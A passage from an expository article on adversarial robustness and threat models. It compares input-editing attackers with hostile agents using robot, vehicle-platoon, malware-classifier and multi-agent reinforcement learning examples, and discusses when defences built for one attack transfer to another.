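Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues note, for example, that a social media site might ban a user after the first forbidden upload, leaving the attacker little chance to experiment. They add that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to commit first, because the defender can then collect examples of the attack and train on them. If the defender's software is frozen, the attacker has this advantage instead, while a trading firm that retrains every week at least forces the attacker to learn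 in less than a week.

### Small edits and hostile behaviour

Researchers sometimes test one method against both kinds of attacker. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023), for example, the attacker makes small edits to the victim's input in single-agent tasks and controls the opponent in two-player games. A good result in one of these tests is weak evidence that the method will do well in the other.

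A delivery robot receives the position x of a person in a corridor, between 0 and 10 metres, and the weight w on the robot's tray. The tray is empty, so the true weight is 0. The person starts at 2 metres and can walk anywhere in the corridor but cannot reach the tray. An input-editing attacker can change either number by up to 0.1.

Suppose the robot works normally while x is below 8 and freezes otherwise. At the start, no edit of 0.1 can disturb it, but the person can stop it by walking to the far end. Repeating the editing test with the person at 9 metres would not expose the fault either, because the robot wrongly freezes there with or without the edit.

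Now suppose a different robot ignores the person and stops whenever the weight w exceeds 0.05, as if somebody had loaded the tray. The person cannot stop this robot by walking around, but an attacker who edits w by 0.1 can.

At the start, the editor can produce any point in a small square around the true reading, from 1.9 to 2.1 in x and from −0.1 to 0.1 in w. The person can produce any point on a line 10 metres long, with w fixed at 0. The square and the line overlap for only 0.2 metres. Like the person's movement, hostile behaviour often changes a few numbers by a large amount and leaves the rest unchanged.

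Guarantees based on smoothness have the same limitation. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes an earlier proof that limits the harm from perturbed inputs according to how much they change the policy's output. If a robot's output changes by at most L for each metre a person moves, editing the person's observed position by 0.1 metres changes the output by at most 0.1L. A person who walks 8 metres can change it by up to 8L, which may be enough to make the robot freeze.

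In one published model of a platoon, by contrast, hostile driving does little and false data does harm. *Impact Sensitivity Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Against Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Huisman, Murguia and colleagues, 2023) models an attacker who can add false values of limited size to a car's six measured or received signals. The paper calculates a region that contains every state the attacker could bring about, and uses the region's size to measure the possible damage.

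In their equations, the true speed of the car ahead affects the follower's gap but not its spacing error, the difference between the actual gap and the intended one. A hostile driver who reports truthfully therefore cannot push the follower away from its intended gap, however hard they brake, but one who sends false data can. This holds only in the idealised model, which ignores delays and the limits of the brakes.

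Huisman and colleagues also compare two ways of programming the same controller, which respond identically when all the readings are true but differently when an attacker falsifies them. Picking the better version reduces the damage from false data but makes no difference against a hostile driver.

### When one test covers the other

A test with edited inputs does cover hostile behaviour if it includes every observation that the attacker could cause, at every moment of the interaction. Write h for everything the victim has observed so far, R(h) for the observations the attacker could cause next, and E(h) for those the test allows. If

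R(h) ⊆ E(h) for every h the attacker could bring about,

then any rule that the victim's actions obey throughout the test will also hold against the attacker. For example, software that blocks every payment above 85 does so whatever the seller writes. Its designer doesn't need to know which messages a seller might invent, because the rule covers all of them.

The condition has to hold over the whole interaction because small changes add up. Suppose a test takes a speed reading every tenth of a second and allows readings within 0.8 m/s of a steady 30 m/s. If a driver starts to brake at 8 m/s², the first reading is 29.2 m/s, which is allowed, but the next is 28.4 m/s, which is not.

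The test must also judge the victim's actions by the situation its observations describe. An attacker who edits the speed reading can make the car ahead appear to slow down when it hasn't. A follower that ignores the false reading loses nothing and may score better than one that brakes. If the car ahead has really slowed down, ignoring the reading ends in a crash. A test that covers every reachable observation can therefore still reward the wrong behaviour if the world behind the observations stays the same.

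Pierazzi and colleagues prove a similar one-way relation for classifiers. A real app can fool the classifier only if some list of input numbers, within the limits that real apps impose, would fool it too. Ruling out all such lists therefore rules out the attack, but finding one does not prove that an attack exists, because the attacker may be unable to build an app that produces it. Adding code to change one input usually also changes others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Similarly, a driver who wants to show the follower a lower speed also has to show it a shrinking gap.

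### Experiments on defences built for the wrong attack

A defence may still help against attacks it was not designed for. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They trained classifiers on examples that take little compute to generate but that no real attacker could or would produce, and then tested the classifiers against realistic attacks.

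In one task, a program had to recognise network traffic from hijacked computers. On one dataset, every realistic attack fooled the program before the extra training and none did afterwards, even though the training examples broke the rules of real network traffic. The same approach helped little or not at all with malicious Windows programs.

The results for text fell in between. The unrealistic attack misspelled words, and the realistic ones replaced them with synonyms. On a set of offensive tweets, a classifier without extra training got 18% of the sentences right under one synonym attack. Training on misspellings raised this to 28%, while training on a different synonym attack raised it to 45%. Using up to four times as many misspelled examples did not close the gap. A proofreading program removed 87% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7% of the synonym ones. Training on misspellings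 takes less compute, but it would have prepared a system with a spelling checker for an attack it would rarely face.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help when they change the input in a similar direction and by a similar amount to the realistic ones. Their results only partly support this. On two of the three network datasets, the realistic attack changed the input about four times as much as the unrealistic one, yet the protection was complete. In the text tasks, the changes matched well in both direction and size, but the protection was weak. The explanation may be right for the malware, but a designer could not have used it to predict which of the other two defences would work.

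Unrealistic examples are appealing because they are faster to generate. In this study, a realistic attack took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long. A developer can reasonably train on unrealistic examples first, but has to use realistic attacks to find out whether the training worked.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared both kinds of disturbance in teams of agents. In more than 82,000 experiments, they trained teams to control robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids, then disturbed the agents' observations, their actions or the environment. Teams that withstood disturbances to every member's actions could still fail when a single member's observations were disturbed. Under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best also tended to be the most robust, but this link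 weakened as the disturbances grew. Good performance in normal operation is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will cope with a serious attack.

The study also distinguishes robustness, how well a team performs during a disturbance, from resilience, how well it recovers afterwards. A team can have either without the other. A threat model should specify which one a test measures, because a count of collisions would miss the failure of a platoon that survives an attack but never returns to its normal spacing.

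A defence can also fail because it assumes a limit that the attacker doesn't face. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked a malware classifier that had been hardened so that attackers would have to change more of its inputs to evade it. This didn't stop them, because they could copy as much code from harmless apps as they needed. They got every malicious app past the classifier except those their software failed to process. They had full knowledge of the classifier, so the result shows that the defence can fail, but not how easily an outsider would find the attack.

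Gilmer and colleagues did something similar to a handwritten-digit classifier that had resisted all known attacks within a set limit on how much each pixel could change. When they altered the background as much as they liked but left the digit readable, the classifier failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also made it fail, typically within six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

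They also describe a sign that a test has failed. An attacker with more options can always imitate one with fewer, so it should do at least as much damage. If a car appears safer against an attacker who can both drive and edit the car's inputs than against one who can only drive, the search for attacks was too weak.

### The case for assuming the worst

Many security engineers would object that a detailed threat model makes too many assumptions that an attacker could break. Pierazzi and colleagues assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the classifier, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Worst-case assumptions are simpler to state and compare. The designer doesn't have to guess the attacker's habits, and the model covers an attacker who does break into a sensor or radio link.

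These are good arguments, but they don't justify the usual limit to small edits, because an attacker who controls a sensor has little reason to stay within it. But if there is no limit and the attacker can set every input at will, a car cannot tell an open road from a wall, and no policy can keep it safe. Gilmer and colleagues therefore want threat models in which neither side always wins.

Protection against the worst case also has a price in normal use. Suppose a hardened system loses c when nobody attacks and gains g when somebody does. It is worth having only if attacks make up more than

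c / (c + g)

of the situations it meets. Gilmer and colleagues show this trade-off for one hardened image classifier, which beats the ordinary version only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. At that break-even point, the loss in normal use is about a thirteenth of the gain under attack. The calculation also assumes that the attackers keep to the rules the defence was built for.

Ian Goodfellow argues that security depends more on how easily an attacker can find and repeat a mistake than on how many mistakes a classifier makes overall. His co-authors suggest that a classifier that makes more mistakes should be easier to attack. KataGo's rare but repeatable blunder supports Goodfellow's view.

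A threat model should assume the worst about what the attacker knows, because a manufacturer cannot take back a leaked control law and an outsider can often work out the important parts by watching the car. A designer can still rely on physical limits when considering hostile drivers, since a car needs the same distance to stop whether or not its software is secret. The designer should write a separate threat model for an attacker who has broken into the car.

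The attacker's budget and the number of hostile agents are harder to fix in advance, because a richer or better organised attacker may always appear. A tester should therefore try several values of each and report where the result changes. Testing Dunn's attack at a single density of hostile cars, for example, would not have revealed the threshold above which the disturbance grows.
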